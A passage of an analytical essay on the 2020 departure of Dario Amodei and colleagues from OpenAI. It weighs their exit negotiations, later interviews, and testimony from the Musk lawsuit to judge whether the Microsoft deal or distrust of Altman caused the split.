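Relations among the executives got worse. A few months after the November 2019 promotion, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another senior executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

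By March 2020 the tension was so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her own way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair", Hagey and Jin write. Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. What Brockman called bureaucracy may have included the kind of checks that safety staff wanted, but Hagey and Jin do not describe the processes.

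Other colleagues found the Amodei group difficult. The group had private Slack channels and used safety jargon that outsiders could not follow. One former colleague told Roose that Dario would declare that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that appealing to safety became a shortcut to winning any argument. Managers suspected him of using safety to gain control over decisions, and he believed they would drop any safety measure that got in the way of business.

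### The exit negotiations

Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Roose reports another condition, that the safety team be able to veto new product releases. QbitAI calls this veto the key demand and adds that Amodei would have led the team himself.

These conditions are compatible, since Roose describes several. Each journalist picked the ones that fit their account of the quarrel. Together, the conditions would have given Amodei independence from Altman's authority and a veto over any launch. Someone might well ask for that out of fear that commercial pressure would override safety, or out of a wish to run the company. According to Long, Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto and hoped that asking for it would push him toward a compromise.

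During the talks, the seven future founders of Anthropic used a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", to discuss whom to hire, where to find money and how many GPUs they would need. Once it was clear that Altman would not agree, they hired lawyers to negotiate what they called the divorce, and Daniela led the negotiations for their side. The group could take some internal research documents and had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI employees, after which it could not approach others for a year. Both sides also promised not to disparage each other in public, which may be one reason so much of this story has come from unnamed people.

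Amodei announced the departures at an online staff meeting in December 2020. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and moments later OpenAI cut the seven off from the meeting, their email and their laptops. Including the people they recruited, about a dozen left.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo about two kinds of AI company. A market company such as OpenAI tries to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is the strongest evidence in Hagey and Jin's account that commerce was part of the disagreement, even though they leave out Microsoft. It also shows that Amodei wanted less commerce, but still some. In 2021 he planned for Anthropic to be a laboratory of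 about 50 people, but he estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion.

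## What the participants have said on the record

The people involved in the split have seldom discussed it on the record. When they have, they have talked more about trust than about Microsoft, and their tone has hardened over the years.

### The farewell of December 2020

When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on December 29, 2020, it gave no reason. It wrote that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that they said would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman thanked them and said he looked forward to collaborating with them for years to come. OpenAI also quoted Amodei's remarks to staff earlier that month, in which he thanked Altman by name and said that they shared the goal of safe AGI.

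The remark about products is the only hint of a disagreement. It is consistent with the group disliking how commercial OpenAI was becoming, but it describes what they wanted to do next, which may not be what they objected to. The friendly tone is weak evidence that they left on good terms, given the non-disparagement agreement that Hagey and Jin reported.

Mira Murati, who had led the API rollout, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called safety "a key part" of her new role. Murati said OpenAI would put its models into products partly to gain experience with deploying them safely. According to Roose, Amodei had asked for a safety team that could veto releases. OpenAI instead gave responsibility for safety to the executive who was also in charge of products. This has an advantage, since a safety team that works apart from the product staff may learn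 about problems late. But it also means that the person who has to delay a launch is responsible for its success.

### Amodei's explanations, 2022 to 2026

In *Anthropic AI*, a page of public notes on the company, Matuschak quotes an early press report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. Daniela Amodei did not mention Microsoft in the explanation Matuschak quotes from a March 2022 video. She said the founders wanted to bring their group together for a "focused kind of research bet" on AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on.

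In November 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei why he had left OpenAI. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said it was false that his group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, although there had been "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal". He also denied that they left because they disliked commercialization. His group had built GPT-3, the model that OpenAI commercialized, and he had been involved in commercializing it.

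He said the important question was how to build very powerful AI. He wanted a cautious, straightforward and honest approach, and he wanted safety to be more than something a company talks about "because it helps with recruiting". He declined to discuss anyone else's vision. He thought it was unproductive to argue with a boss who has a different vision, and better to leave with people you trust and show that your own way works.

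He was blunter when the technology newsletter Big Technology (2025) interviewed him and his colleagues for a profile. "The leaders of a company, they have to be trustworthy people," he said, and if they are insincere, anyone working for them is "just contributing to something bad". He also said that training the models had not given him control over many other decisions, which the profile lists as when to release models, how to deploy them, personnel matters and how OpenAI presented itself to the public. Several of these decisions become more important once a laboratory has customers. Jack Clark told the newsletter that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views and the other half working.

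In June 2026, Amodei told Emily Chang in Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* that the group disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He said that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. The feeling that someone was dishonest and did not hold the values they professed made it hard to stay, he said. He did not name Altman in this answer, but Chang had just been asking about their relationship.

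These explanations are compatible, and the later ones are not necessarily more truthful. Amodei may have become more open because the non-disparagement agreement lapsed, or because Anthropic and OpenAI had become fierce competitors. He ended the 2026 answer by saying that "we'll see who wins in the market" and in the court of public opinion. Blaming dishonest leaders helps Anthropic in both. It would be more awkward for him to blame a cloud company's money, since by 2025 Anthropic had taken $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google.

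Amodei told Fridman that his reasons for leaving were tied to the "race to the top", his idea that a company can improve its rivals' behavior by succeeding with good practices that they then copy. But in 2020 the departing group had told OpenAI to expect more research and less product development from them. The race to the top depends on competing in the market, so his explanation may also be partly hindsight, shaped by what Anthropic later became.

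He is still the best available source on his own motives, but he is less reliable on why about a dozen other people left, and his impression that someone was dishonest does not establish that they were.

### The evidence from court

Several people had to testify under oath because of Musk's lawsuit. Ilya Sutskever, who had set the direction of research jointly with Amodei, gave the testimony that bears most directly on the Amodei group. In an October 2025 deposition, lawyers asked him about a 52-page memo he had sent to OpenAI's independent directors, in which he accused Altman of setting executives against one another. One of his examples was that Altman had taken no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but thought overall that they were unfair and that Altman should have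 rejected them outright.

Sutskever's account partly supports both the complaint that Altman avoided giving people clear answers and the suspicion that Amodei was seeking power. Sutskever was not a neutral observer, because Amodei's demand would have taken away his authority over research. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had cut off quarterly donations of $5 million, and that he and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, far less than OpenAI needed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered that he could not have put $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy, referring to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. That value reflects how well the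 investment turned out and does not show that OpenAI had exhausted its donors in 2019.

Molo also listed people who had accused Altman of deception, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes Altman as trying to evade these questions by asking for specific testimony and saying he was unaware of some of the allegations. A lawyer's question is not evidence, and the Amodeis were not among the four witnesses who, according to Molo, had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman disagreed with those four and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". In the two outlets' reports, his testimony did not address what the Amodei group had thought of the Microsoft deal.

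Murati, one of the four, said in recorded testimony that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The Amodei group made much the same complaint, and Murati, who was promoted when Amodei left, had no obvious reason to take its side. Her testimony makes it more believable that Altman had a pattern of doing this, but it cannot establish what he told Amodei about Microsoft's terms in 2019.

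Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury about an earlier staff meeting at which Musk announced that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. Achiam called Musk's rushed plans for AGI unsafe and reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a joke trophy engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam now works for the main rival of Amodei's company, Anthropic, so he has little reason to flatter Amodei. The story suggests that Amodei already valued people who objected to haste before OpenAI had anything to sell.

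Brockman's view of the departures comes mostly from the journalists' accounts. He disclosed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, although he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). Anything he says to defend the company's commercial turn therefore comes from someone who gained enormously from it.

### Does Amodei's denial settle the matter?

When Fridman asked about the Microsoft explanation, Amodei, who was at OpenAI at the time, said it was false. His denial rules out a simple version of the story, in which researchers who disapproved of making money left because OpenAI took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Some people think it settles the question entirely.

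But Amodei also told Fridman that there were many questions about how to do the deal. The quarrel Roose reported, over Microsoft's power to block a merger, was about both honesty and the terms of the deal. Amodei's statement doesn't rule out that someone could have accepted the investment in principle and still left because of what OpenAI promised Microsoft, or because of how its chief executive described those promises.

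This reply goes too far if every complaint about Altman's conduct during a negotiation counts as a complaint about commercialization, because then no evidence could count against the commercial explanation. Amodei began to distrust Altman in 2018 over who would run OpenAI, before there was a Microsoft deal. It would help to know whether he would have stayed if a leader he trusted had signed the same contract.

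After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was initially excited about the idea (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). OpenAI was by then much more dependent on Microsoft than in 2020, so the Amodeis would have had less reason to welcome a return if the partnership itself had driven them out. Anthropic's interest suggests that they cared more about who led OpenAI. But the talks were very brief, Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and Amodei might have hoped to renegotiate with Microsoft once he was in charge.

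### The group's own part in scaling and selling

A more hostile argument is that the group cannot have left over safety, because it did so much to create the situation it complained about. OpenAI needed a rich partner because it wanted to train very large models, and Amodei led the work on the largest, GPT-3. Big Technology reports that GPT-3 took 50% to 60% of the company's computing power and cost tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic then went into the same business. By July 2025 its annualized revenue was nearly $4.5 billion, mostly from selling access to its models through an API, as OpenAI had begun to do with GPT-3.

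The group replies that scaling was the reason to worry about safety. Amodei told Fridman that he and his collaborators had pursued scaling and safety together. Clark told Big Technology that Amodei looked at the technology and "assumed it would work", and that anyone who expects AI to become as smart as a person has to worry about safety. On this view, a laboratory that avoids large models cannot study their dangers or influence the companies that build them.

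This reply is coherent, and it explains why the same people could build GPT-3 and worry about its release. It doesn't prove that safety was their motive, because an ambitious group that only wanted to run its own laboratory would also have built large models and sold them. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that without the rivalry between the two companies, the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly. That is an argument against the group's strategy, but the group could still have been sincere about it.

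In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that the company's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become "standard across the industry, including at Anthropic". The comparison is fair up to a point, since Amodei, like OpenAI's leaders before him, planned a research laboratory and ended up running a large business. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled that Amodei had promised to lead a very small company. Schmidt had expected "a very interesting research lab". Anthropic tried to stay below 150 employees until its chatbot, Claude, took off in 2023.

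What Anthropic did later is weak evidence of what its founders wanted in 2020, since they may have changed their minds when they faced the same bills, though it is better evidence of what they could accept. Amodei now defends selling to businesses by arguing that demanding customers give the company an incentive to improve its models. That position is hard to reconcile with a principled objection to commerce.

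Amodei's handling of an investor at Anthropic is easier to reconcile with his claim that the issue was how to commercialize AI. When Sam Bankman-Fried directed a reported $500 million from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, into Anthropic for a stake of about 13.6%, Amodei had seen enough warning signs to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Microsoft, by contrast, got an effective veto over any merger in return for its $1 billion investment in OpenAI.
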